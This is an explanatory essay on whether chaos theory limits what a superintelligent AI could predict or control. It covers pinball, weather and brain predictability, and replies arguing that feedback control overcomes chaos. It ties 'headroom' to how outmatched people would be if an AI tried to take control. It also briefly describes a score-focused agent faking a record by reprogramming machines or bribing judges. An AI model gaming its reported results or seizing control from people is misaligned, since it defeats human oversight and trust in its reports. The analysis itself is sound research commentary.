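# Superintelligence is not omniscience: chaos theory as a limit on AI prediction and control

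## The claim that chaos limits every intelligence, and the physics behind it

Chaos theory is the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially with time, so a forecast that starts nearly right soon becomes useless. The weather is the standard example. In April 2023, two researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, applied chaos theory to the debate over how powerful an AI could become. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argued that chaos limits what any mind can predict, and that extra intelligence does little to extend that limit.

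"Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience" challenges the assumption that there is "ample headroom" above humans, meaning that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people in almost every domain. It defines a superintelligence as a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability and arbitrarily large computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. This definition is about as generous as possible, which helps the argument because no weaker mind can do what such a mind cannot.

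A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), defines headroom as the gap between human skill at a task and the best possible skill, which is the ceiling. In tic-tac-toe, humans are already at the ceiling, since almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw. In chess, the ceiling is well above human skill, and the best program has been stronger than the best human since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the next move once the ball has bounced more than a few times, so the ceiling is low for both people and machines. The amount of headroom affects how badly outmatched people would be if an AI tried to take control from them.

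A low ceiling on one skill does not settle whether AI could far surpass humans overall. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objected that headroom, the room to improve on human performance, is a separate topic from omniscience. An AI that could imitate ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking at a hundred times human speed, would leave humanity far behind without being omniscient. The objection is fair, and Heninger and Johnson grant that many tasks have ample headroom. Their claim is best applied task by task, to skills that depend on forecasting a chaotic system.

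Heninger and Johnson mention two reasons to expect that intelligence could increase without limit: it would be suspicious if humans happened to be near the maximum possible intelligence, and machines already beat people at some tasks. They also point to an idea from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could do all the calculations. For such a mind, now called Laplace's demon, he wrote that "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. If the world is predictable in this way, more intelligence should always bring more foresight.

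Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made the same claim before Laplace, in an early eighteenth-century passage quoted in ChaosBook, an online graduate textbook by Predrag Cvitanović and colleagues. His example was a set of spheres colliding in free space, which is now a standard example of chaos.

Heninger and Johnson's argument is compatible with a deterministic world. They reply to Laplace that only his demon has exact knowledge of the present. For many systems, approximate knowledge is enough to predict the future approximately. In a chaotic system, it is enough only for a limited time, after which the forecast is no longer useful.

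### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Suppose two copies of a system start in almost the same state, a small distance δ₀ apart. In a chaotic system the distance between them grows on average as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The same formula describes a forecast, with the real system as one copy and the forecaster's model as the other. If λ is positive, the error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in every interval of length 1/λ, which is the Lyapunov time.

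A chaotic system must amplify small errors exponentially and also keep its motion within bounds, so that paths which have separated repeatedly fold back and mix with one another. Exponential growth alone is not enough. Multiplying by 1.1 at each step, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), also drives neighbouring values apart exponentially, but they head predictably towards infinity. Chaotic systems are still deterministic. Each exact state has exactly one future, and prediction is limited only because nobody knows the exact state.

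The prediction horizon follows directly from the formula. Let Δ be the largest error a forecaster can tolerate. The forecast stops being useful when δ(t) reaches Δ, and solving for the time gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The prediction horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error δ₀, so extending it linearly requires exponentially more precise measurements. Most of the argument depends on this. A measurement a thousand times more precise adds about 6.9 Lyapunov times to the horizon, and another thousandfold improvement adds the same amount, however much harder it is to achieve. If an initial error of one millionth of Δ gives a horizon of ten seconds, a horizon of twenty seconds requires an error of one trillionth of Δ.

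More computing power does not remove this limit. Heninger and Johnson list several sources of error besides the measuring instrument: theories untested outside a certain range, rounding in the calculation, outside forces that the model omits, and thermal and quantum noise at small scales. Unlimited computing power would remove only the rounding error, and the largest remaining error would then set the horizon. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, states essentially the same formula as a bound on any algorithmic agent. Ganguly also argues, with only a sketch of a proof, that no such agent can work out its own horizon for every possible environment, though the calculation can be easy in a particular environment, as pinball shows.

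A ceiling on prediction requires a smallest error that nobody can get below, which is why quantum mechanics comes into the argument. Logarithmic returns alone don't set a ceiling, because a mind that could always measure ten times better could always predict slightly further ahead.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes a simplified pinball game that also opens ChaosBook and can be worked through by hand. Three disks of radius R are arranged in an equilateral triangle on a flat, frictionless table, with a gap of L between each pair. The ball moves at constant speed and loses no energy when it bounces off the disks. The player launches it once, aiming to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

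Two balls move in the same direction along parallel lines a tiny distance db apart. They strike the first disk at slightly different points, and because the disk is round, its surface faces a slightly different way at each point, with a difference in angle of dθ. If a ball's line of travel misses the centre of the disk by a distance b, then b = R sin θ, so db = R cos θ dθ.

A mirror turned by one degree turns the reflected ray by two, and the same holds here: the two balls leave the disk at an angle of 2dθ to each other. They then travel at least a distance L before they meet another disk, by which time they are at least 2L dθ apart. Substituting for dθ gives

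new error ≥ 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db

since cos θ is never more than 1. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. After N bounces the factor is at least 5^N.

Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom. After six bounces, the error is still less than two thousandths of a millimetre, too small for a player to notice. After twelve, it is 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one of the two balls hits a disk in the centre, the other misses it. At a speed of 1 m/s, the twelve bounces take roughly 0.6 seconds.

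In the horizon formula, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce, and Δ is the 2 cm radius. A millionfold improvement in the starting measurement adds ln(10⁶)/ln 5 ≈ 8.6 predictable bounces, or eight or nine in practice. These figures somewhat overstate how many bounces can be predicted, because Heninger's inequality leaves out the separation the balls already had before the bounce, any uncertainty in their speed or direction, and the stronger scattering of off-centre hits. Each of these would make the error grow faster.

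### Does quantum mechanics stop the player at an atom's width?

Heninger says that nobody could predict more than twelve bounces, even in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out determining the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom. The more precisely an object's position is determined, the less definite its momentum becomes, and the product of the two uncertainties is at least ħ/2, where ħ is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Heninger argues that trying to determine the position more finely than an atom's width would make the velocity so uncertain that the forecast would fail after a similar number of bounces.

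This is wrong for an object as heavy as a pinball. Heninger does not do the calculation, but for an 80 g ball that takes 0.05 seconds to cross the 5 cm gap, fixing the position to within 10⁻¹⁰ m makes the velocity uncertain by about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ m/s. By the next bounce, that adds about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ m of uncertainty to the ball's position. This is negligible, so the position could be fixed much more precisely.

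*Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) gives a method for finding the smallest possible error. If the ball's initial position is uncertain by a, its error on reaching the next disk is a plus the drift caused by its uncertain velocity. That drift is ħt/(2ma) for a ball of mass m and a flight time t, so it grows as a shrinks. The total error is smallest when the two terms are equal, where it is √(2ħt/m). For the pinball this is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, roughly a hundredth of the width of a proton and nine million times smaller than an atom.

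From there, the error takes about 22 bounces to grow to the size of a disk. The table gives the horizon for this and several coarser starting points, assuming the error grows fivefold with each bounce.

| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (an atom's width) | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ m (a million times finer) | 20.5 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ m (quantum limit) | 21.8 |

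So Heninger's number is too low by ten bounces, or half a second of play, but there is still a limit on prediction. Albrecht and Phillips also count the separation the balls had before each collision, which raises the factor by which each bounce multiplies the error from 5 to 6 and lowers the limit to about 20 bounces. In their own example, a game of billiards with a metre between collisions, each collision multiplies the error by about 70, and after only eight collisions quantum uncertainty determines which ball is hit next. A real pinball game would probably become unpredictable well before 22 bounces, because real disks are not perfect circles and their atoms jiggle with heat.

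Heninger explains in an appendix why a fully quantum calculation would not recover the lost information. The ball's wave function begins as a narrow packet whose centre follows the classical path, and each bounce widens the packet at the same rate as the classical error. Once the packet is as wide as the disks, another bounce or two spreads it over the whole table. The equations then give a probability for each place the ball might be, and no amount of intelligence can use those probabilities to predict exactly where an observer will find it.

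A stronger kind of unpredictability can exist even when there is no initial error to grow. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, designed a theoretical pinball machine whose ball carries out the steps of a computer program as it bounces. No general method can tell whether the ball will ever come out, even if its starting point is known exactly. Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, have since proved the same for a single ball on a flat table. But such results need a starting position with infinitely many exact digits, which no real ball has.

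### The argument in four steps

With the physics in place, the reasoning of Heninger and Johnson comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some systems that matter to people, and to any AI that deals with people, are chaotic.
2. No intelligence can forecast the exact future of a chaotic system beyond a short horizon.
3. Planning needs forecasts.
4. Therefore, where such systems matter, intelligence has diminishing returns.

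The first premise is a factual claim about particular systems, chiefly the weather and the human brain, and one has to check it for each one. The second is well supported as long as it is limited to exact prediction. Heninger and Johnson accept that a forecaster can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system long after losing track of its particular path. In the three-disk game, for instance, physicists can calculate how quickly balls escape from between the disks on average, but not when a given ball will leave.

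Chaos can also limit statistical prediction. In some systems the chaos is non-stationary, which means that the averages themselves drift unpredictably. Other chaotic systems are multistable, which means that they settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how they began. Heninger and Johnson think that even the statistics can be impossible to predict in these cases, though a clever enough observer may still find some patterns.

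The third premise is the disputed one. The AI Impacts page has a mild version, that for many tasks a high level of skill requires predicting what will follow from each available choice. Heninger's article *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* has a stronger one, that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. A commenter on the article's LessWrong copy called this a non-sequitur, because the article starts from the unpredictability of an idealised table with no agents and ends with a limit on skill.

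The complaint is persuasive. In the idealised pinball game, the player acts only at the launch, so they can plan exactly as many bounces as they can predict. A real machine has flippers, and good players use them to keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the board. The derivation proves a limit for a player who must decide everything in advance. Extending it to skill in general requires assuming that the player can never act after the launch.

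## How far ahead the weather and the human brain can be predicted

Real systems are more complicated than a pinball table, and nobody can calculate their prediction horizons with a few lines of geometry. The two systems that matter most to the argument are the weather and the human brain. Heninger and Johnson put the horizon for weather at about 10 days. After that, they write, simulations become useless, and a forecaster would do better to guess from past records of the local climate.

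This is about right for a single detailed forecast. Meteorologists correlate a forecast's departures from normal conditions with the departures that occurred, and they usually call the forecast skilful while the correlation stays above 0.6. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that Pangu-Weather, a leading AI weather model, stays above 0.6 for 9.3 days. Forecasting centres can get further with an ensemble, a set of typically 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. As the forecasts drift apart, their average loses detail and approaches normal conditions, whereas a single forecast keeps predicting particular storms in the wrong places.

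### Lorenz's argument for a finite horizon

The horizon formula assumes that small errors and large ones grow at the same rate λ. If so, better measurements always extend the forecast a little, until quantum mechanics sets a limit. In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere could be less predictable than the formula implies, because its smallest errors grow fastest.

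*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double roughly every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. These scales interact, so an error in an eddy eventually affects the cloud and then the whole low-pressure system.

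Suppose forecasters had perfect observations and a model that could predict low-pressure systems seven days ahead. The remaining errors come from the model's grid, because it treats the air inside each grid box as uniform. The forecasters buy a bigger computer and halve the width of the boxes. If errors at the newly resolved scale grow twice as fast, this adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds one and three-quarter days. However often they repeat it, the horizon never passes

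7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

This limit on weather forecasts would be firmer than the one for pinball because it doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. Any error, however small, would limit forecasts to about two weeks. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the limit follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, so much of the support for it comes from simulations.

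In one such test, reported in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran ICON, a physics-based German weather model, with ten levels of uncertainty in the starting state, from today's level down to a thousandth of it. Reducing the uncertainty to a tenth of today's level steadily lengthened the forecast horizon, as the simple formula predicts. Further reductions helped less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact number depends on how much error a user will tolerate.

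### A challenge to the two-week limit

AI has recently improved forecasts within this horizon. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts in 2025, alongside those from its physics-based model. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI system's errors are 5 to 15% lower for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. This gives up to one extra day of warning for rain and snow.

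Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used an AI model to challenge the limit on weather prediction. They note that earlier simulations had put it at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics. They ran Google DeepMind's GraphCast model from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each forecast with the weather that followed, and calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. Then they adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times.

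The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days. In a smaller set optimised over a longer period, some skill remained after 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as meteorologists' usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim concluded that a model can predict the weather for about a month from some starting states.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather of the following weeks. The adjustments may also have compensated for flaws in GraphCast instead of describing the atmosphere more accurately. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and the reduction was smaller on every other day.

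Selz and Craig gave six AI weather models tiny starting errors and found that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In Pangu-Weather, errors grew at the same slow rate however small they were, which would imply that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. GraphCast and some others showed faster early growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in two of the models it disappeared when the researchers switched from graphics chips to ordinary processors. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found that four AI models built to produce ensembles also struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth. A model without this growth is a poor test of whether such growth limits forecasts of the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched real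 weather, which suggests to them that small-scale errors have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing error growth to coarse-graining, the omission of small, fast motions from the training data. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A neural network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, predicted them with about a seventh of the error of a network trained on the full data. Errors in its forecasts also grew about eight times more slowly than in the system itself. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables without the rapid error growth they cause. This helps explain why AI forecasts are so good, but it also makes slow error growth in an AI model weak evidence of slow error growth in the atmosphere.

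In a further test, reported in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting states alone and made small corrections to GraphCast itself, again using knowledge of the later weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting states. They therefore can't tell from the improvement whether the starting states or the model was wrong. They now say their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result is less certain because of overfitting, in which a model is tuned so closely to one stretch of weather that the fit means little.

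Two to three weeks is still the best estimate of the limit for detailed weather forecasts. Forecasters already get about half that far, so Heninger and Johnson are right that there isn't much room to improve on this task.

### What forecasters can predict beyond two weeks

The limit applies to the weather on a particular day. We can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January without tracking individual storms, and slowly changing parts of the climate system can make some conditions predictable months ahead. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that ECMWF's seasonal forecasts correctly predicted the Pacific Ocean's change in 2024 from El Niño, its warm phase, towards La Niña, its cool phase.

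Some researchers now train AI models to predict only these slow components. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, built one that roughly matches ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and beats it on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025) describes a tool that extends skillful forecasts of a large, slow-moving tropical weather pattern by two to eight days. But Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report only a marginally significant upward trend in ECMWF's skill in weeks three and four.

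An AI model can also generate weather without predicting the real weather. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine models for a simulated year each. Some became unstable, drifted or stopped reproducing the seasons, but the stable ones kept producing distinct sequences of weather that depended on their initial conditions.

Statistical predictions are often enough to plan with. Palmer describes how relief agencies choose a threshold probability for an extreme event and send food, medicine and shelter in advance if the probability in the ensemble forecast exceeds it.

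### Evidence of chaos in neurons and brains

There is no comparable forecasting record for the brain, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments on its parts. Heninger and Johnson collected this evidence in AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), which largely follows a 2003 review. Many of the experiments date from the 1980s and 1990s.

One of the clearest examples of chaos in the nervous system comes from the retina, in salamander larvae and in humans. Researchers showed it a flashing light and recorded how its neurons responded. Below 9 flashes a second, each flash produced the same response. Above 9, the response didn't have time to finish before the next flash, and it repeated only on every second flash. Above 12, it repeated on every fourth. Above 15, the response was chaotic, and the human subjects said the light was flickering. This sequence, called period doubling, is a classic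 route from regular behaviour to chaos.

Chaos seems to play a part in memory in rabbits. The neurons in the olfactory bulb, which processes smells, normally fire chaotically. When the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned, the firing becomes periodic, with a different rhythm for each smell.

Other experiments measured the Lyapunov time, here the time it takes for uncertainty about a system's state to double. It was 5 to 10 milliseconds in connected neurons from the guinea pig inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem, and 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in recordings of human epileptic seizures.

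AI Impacts concludes that the brain can be inherently unpredictable "at time scales of less than 1 second", even to an observer with the best possible knowledge of its state. This conclusion confuses the doubling time with the prediction horizon. An initial error a millionth of the size the observer can tolerate takes about 20 doublings to become too large, which is 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for the olivary neurons and 6 to 10 seconds for a brain in a seizure. These times are still short, but they apply to the electrical state of the tissue and don't establish how far ahead someone could predict what a person will say or do.

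It is also unclear whether a healthy brain as a whole is chaotic. The usual evidence is the electroencephalogram (EEG), in which each electrode on the scalp records the combined activity of millions of neurons. Activity during a seizure is clearly chaotic and relatively simple. Some researchers have found signs of chaos in normal EEGs, but others have shown that certain kinds of random noise produce much the same signs.

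AI Impacts says that either noise or chaos would be a serious barrier to prediction. Noise in a stable system makes a forecast less precise by a limited amount, whereas one small disturbance in a chaotic system can eventually change everything that follows.

Newer research hasn't resolved this. Taro Toyoizumi, a neuroscientist at the Japanese institute RIKEN, says in the institute's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) that researchers have disturbed a single neuron and watched the effect spread quickly through its neighbours. He says it is still debated whether this is a butterfly effect. According to an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, the evidence supports the related idea that the brain operates at the boundary between order and disorder, but is far from definitive.

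### Does atomic noise reach behaviour?

Heat keeps the atoms in a brain in constant random motion, which nobody can track in detail. Whether this makes behaviour unpredictable in principle depends on how much the motion affects larger parts of the brain, such as neurons and networks of neurons.

Like a brain, a computer is made of jittering atoms, but engineers design each bit to stay at 0 or 1, so the jitter averages out and the same program gives the same result every time. AI Impacts calls this a non-chaotic mesoscale, an intermediate scale that shields large-scale behaviour from microscopic noise. If the brain has one, the important uncertainty comes from what a person sees and hears. But if every level amplifies the noise from the level below, two identical brains in identical rooms would eventually behave differently, and no feasible measurement would let anyone predict how.

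AI Impacts argues that no level of the brain is always free of chaos. Single neurons, for example, can be chaotic. One in the spiny lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a small nerve centre that controls the stomach, operates near the boundary between periodic and chaotic firing. At the scale of proteins, the best examples come from outside the human brain. Some birds appear to sense the Earth's magnetic field through a quantum effect in their eyes, but AI Impacts knows of no evidence of anything similar in the human brain.

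The main weakness of this case is that the evidence comes from different animals and different conditions. It shows that chaos is possible at most scales, but nobody has traced a disturbance from atoms to an action. AI Impacts acknowledges that such a chain is hard to show, though it thinks one probably exists in some important part of the brain in some circumstances.

The brain also seems to suppress disturbances. The Transmitter asked 14 experts on complex systems whether the brain is too chaotic to control, and several stressed how strongly it regulates itself. One, who studies the stomatogastric system of crustaceans, writes that the animals cope with temperature swings of more than 20 °C. Another, Kanaka Rajan, writes that neural circuits reduce their own chaos when an animal attends to faint sensory signals. Theorists predicted this effect, and recordings from several brain areas later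 confirmed it.

Averages may be stable even where chaos persists. Toyoizumi and his colleague Yu Terada built a chaotic neural network that estimated where an object was. Its neurons fired irregularly from moment to moment, but over time each fired about as often as it should have, given the probability that the object was in the place that neuron represented.

This kind of averaging can fail if the chaos is non-stationary, so that the averages drift, or multistable, so that they depend on the system's starting state. For example, some small networks of neurons switch rapidly between two chaotic states with different statistics.

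AI Impacts says that chaos in the brain is often non-stationary and multistable, but agrees that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance. Habits, for example, can last for years, and they would be unpredictable if everything a brain does were chaotic in this way. The claim about chaos is more plausible for particular thoughts and choices, especially when a person could easily choose either option.

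### Whole brain emulation and the random-number reply

Heninger and Johnson also consider how hard it would be to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. One possible route is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. To keep the simulation manageable, its builders would want to describe each neuron with a few variables. Heninger and Johnson argue that no such description will be good enough if the neuron is chaotic, especially if its chaos is non-stationary or multistable. The builders would have to simulate the neuron's proteins, and perhaps its atoms too if the proteins amplify still smaller disturbances.

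If all other approaches to AGI fail, engineers could still copy a brain, so the difficulty of brain emulation puts an upper bound on the difficulty of AGI. Heninger and Johnson reason that if copying a brain is much harder than people thought, forecasters should give more weight to the possibility that AGI is extremely hard.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the article replied that brains do useful and very improbable things, such as getting people to the moon. The commenter argued that there must be an understandable reason for this, presumably that brains use learning algorithms that pick up regularities in the world. Programmers could then write code that works on the same principles. In the commenter's view, chaos has no predictable useful effects beyond those of a random number generator, so a program could use one instead. The commenter accepted that chaos would prevent anyone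 from forecasting a specific person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead, but thought nobody should have expected that anyway.

The rabbit experiments are a partial counterexample, because chaos seems to help store memories in them as well as supply randomness. A random number generator alone would not reproduce the memory storage. But a computer can simulate chaotic equations, and a simulated olfactory bulb could recognise smells without matching any particular rabbit's firing from moment to moment.

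The same distinction weakens the argument about emulation. If atomic noise reaches behaviour, an emulation could not reproduce everything a person was going to do. But an emulation that only had to act as that person plausibly might would not need to track the noise, just as a weather model can simulate a year without matching the real one. It would still need the right statistics, and chaos at the fine scale doesn't always prevent a simplified model from learning them. In Hassanzadeh and colleagues' simplified atmosphere, the network that was not given the 256 fast variables forecast the slow ones better. It is unknown whether neurons can be simplified in the same way.

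An upper bound matters only if no easier route exists. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023 through neural networks trained on large amounts of data, without anyone simulating a human brain neuron by neuron. Chaos in the brain may make emulation harder, but it doesn't prevent progress through training.

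## Whether a system that cannot be forecast can still be controlled

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, called Heninger's conclusion about skill a non-sequitur. In a long reply under Heninger's pinball article, Gwern accepts that the ball's bounces are unpredictable but denies that this limits how well anyone can play.

The best evidence for this is Heninger's own description of professional pinball. The player catches the ball on a flipper, aims it up a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns it to the flippers, and then repeats the shot. The player has to predict only one shot at a time, over a part of the board where the ball's path isn't chaotic. Gwern says that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop only because they are exhausted. He cites no record of this, but a much shorter run would be enough to support the point. These players would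 score the same whether the limit on prediction were 13 bounces or 1,200.

Heninger treats the same facts as support for a ceiling, because chaos forces players into the predictable parts of the board, and in a footnote he calls the result "a pretty boring game". But this restricts only how players score, and they can still score very highly. Gwern suspects that most of the difficulty of pinball is in learning the machine's rules and mastering the flippers. Once a player has done both, it hardly matters what would happen a hundred steps later.

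Gwern also imagines an agent with two possible actions. One leads into an environment that nobody can predict even a step ahead, and the other gives the largest possible reward. A good agent always takes the reward and never needs to learn anything about the chaos. This disproves the claim that chaos always lowers the best achievable performance, though it doesn't show how often real tasks let an agent avoid chaos so easily.

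An agent that cared only about its recorded score wouldn't have to play well. Gwern's *Hacking Pinball High Scores* (2025) lists dozens of ways to convince someone that you hold the record. A cheat could pay a professional to play, steer the ball from outside with magnets, reprogram the machine, bribe the judge or edit a photograph. They could also redefine the record as the highest score in Nevada, or build a new machine that nobody else has played. Chaos theory rules out none of these methods, but most require access to the machine or a judge who can be fooled, so other people could still stop them.

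### Fast reactions in place of foresight

Gwern argues that speed, prediction and force can substitute for one another. A controller that reacts very quickly can manage with poor forecasts and weak pushes, while a slow one needs better forecasts or stronger pushes.

One of his examples is a robot hand from the Ishikawa laboratory in Japan that plays rock-paper-scissors. A high-speed camera detects the shape the opponent's hand is starting to make, and the robot makes the winning shape in time, without modeling what the opponent is thinking. Another example is the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma for nuclear fusion. The plasma is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fairly simple control systems correct it faster than that.

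Control theory distinguishes open-loop control from feedback control. An open-loop controller chooses every action in advance, with no later observation or correction, as the player does in Heninger's idealised game. A feedback controller observes the system repeatedly and corrects it each time, so its forecasts need to stay accurate only until the next correction.

### A worked example of controlling chaos

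The study of chaos has revealed limits on prediction, but it has also produced ways to control chaotic systems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny adjustments can make a chaotic system behave regularly.

Their method uses unstable periodic orbits, which are repeating paths that a system would follow forever if it started exactly on one. A chaotic system has infinitely many of them. It often passes close to one but never stays, because any small deviation from the orbit grows. The controller waits until the system comes near the chosen orbit, then makes a small correction each time the system starts to drift away.

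A simple equation that biologists use to model animal populations shows how this works:

x → rx(1−x)

Here x is the population as a fraction of some maximum, and r sets how fast it grows. At r = 3.9 the population changes chaotically from one step to the next. But one value, called a fixed point, leads back to itself. Solving x = rx(1−x) gives x = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.7436. The slope of the function at that point is 2 − r = −1.9, so a small error changes sign and grows 1.9-fold at each step. Without correction, an error of 10⁻⁶ reaches 0.1 in about 18 steps.

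Now suppose that a controller can change r slightly at each step. Near the fixed point, a change of Δr shifts the next value of x by about 0.1907Δr. If x is currently a distance d from the fixed point, then

next d ≈ −1.9d + 0.1907Δr

The controller can cancel the error at the next step by choosing Δr = 9.97d. It can't measure d perfectly, but if each measurement is wrong by at most 10⁻⁶, the correction leaves an error of at most 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. The next correction removes that error and leaves a new one of about the same size. The error therefore stays within about 2 × 10⁻⁶ for as long as the controller keeps working, and r never has to change by more than about 0.00003.

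If the controller can change r by up to 0.01, it must wait to begin until x comes within 0.001 of the fixed point, which typically takes several hundred steps. The first correction then reduces an error of 0.001 to about 0.00001.

The method also works on physical objects. Later in 1990, researchers at a US Navy laboratory used it to steady a metal ribbon that was buckling chaotically in a magnetic field. Something similar may happen in a rabbit's olfactory bulb. According to AI Impacts, when the rabbit recognises a smell, the firing of its neurons seems to settle onto one of the unstable periodic orbits within the chaos.

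The population equation also illustrates Gwern's point about substitutes. If the controller observes and corrects x only every tenth step, the error grows about 610-fold between corrections, to 6 × 10⁻⁴. To keep the error at 2 × 10⁻⁶, the controller would need measurements about 320 times more precise.

Gwern also goes too far in arguing that if a chaotic system is extremely sensitive at some points, it must be extremely insensitive at others, so a controller can avoid the sensitive ones. This is true of some systems but not all. In a system that repeatedly doubles a number and keeps only the part after the decimal point, small errors double at every step, whatever the number is. Feedback control doesn't depend on Gwern's claim, because it can hold a system at a point where errors grow.

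### How much information a controller needs

The data-rate theorem, which control theorists developed around 2000, gives the minimum rate of information that feedback control requires. If errors grow by a factor of a at each step, the controller must receive more than log₂ a bits per step on average. Each bit can halve the range of states that the system might be in, but the system's own motion multiplies that range by a at each step, so the controller needs enough bits to shrink the range faster than it grows.

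To control the population equation, a controller needs at least log₂ 1.9, or about 0.93, bits of information per step. For three-disk pinball, the minimum is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per bounce. If the ball moves at 1 m/s, it bounces about 20 times a second, so the controller needs roughly 46 bits a second, far less than an ordinary camera records.

Commenters on Heninger's article suggested guiding the ball with a hand or an electromagnet. Suppose a camera could locate the ball to within 0.1 mm, and a magnet could correct its path after every bounce. With the camera alone, one could forecast about three bounces. With the magnet, the error would grow to only about half a millimetre before the next correction, so the ball could stay among the disks indefinitely.

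A forecaster needs as much information as a controller, but needs all of it at the start. To predict a thousand steps of the population equation near its fixed point, a forecaster would need about 930 bits, which means knowing the starting value to about 280 decimal places. No instrument could measure anything that precisely. A controller can collect the same 930 bits over the thousand steps, from fairly coarse measurements.

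A controller needs a good model of the system as well as enough information, and its pushes must be strong enough and affect the right variables. If errors grow in several independent directions, the controller needs as much information as the amounts required for each direction added together.

### Making the system less chaotic

Sometimes a controller needs no information at all. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over at the slightest disturbance. But if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, it stays upright, and it returns to upright after a gentle push. This is Kapitza's pendulum, named after the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza, who explained it in 1951. It stays up if

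a²ω² > 2gl

where a is the amplitude of the shaking, ω is its angular frequency, g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the pendulum. For a 20 cm pendulum and an amplitude of 1 cm, about 32 shakes a second are enough.

The motor shakes at a fixed rate whatever the pendulum does, so this is open-loop control. It works because the shaking makes the upright position stable, so small errors there no longer grow. An upside-down pendulum is an imperfect example on its own because it is unstable but not chaotic. But *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, another reply to this kind of argument, points out that fast vibration can also hold a double pendulum upright. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can move chaotically.

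Chaos limits what anyone can do with a chaotic design, but designers can also choose a different one. *Applications of Chaos* describes a conversation with Hastings Greer, an enthusiast for trebuchets, the medieval siege engines that hobbyists now build to throw pumpkins. A trebuchet design doesn't win competitions if its builders would have to solve the equations of a double pendulum to aim it.

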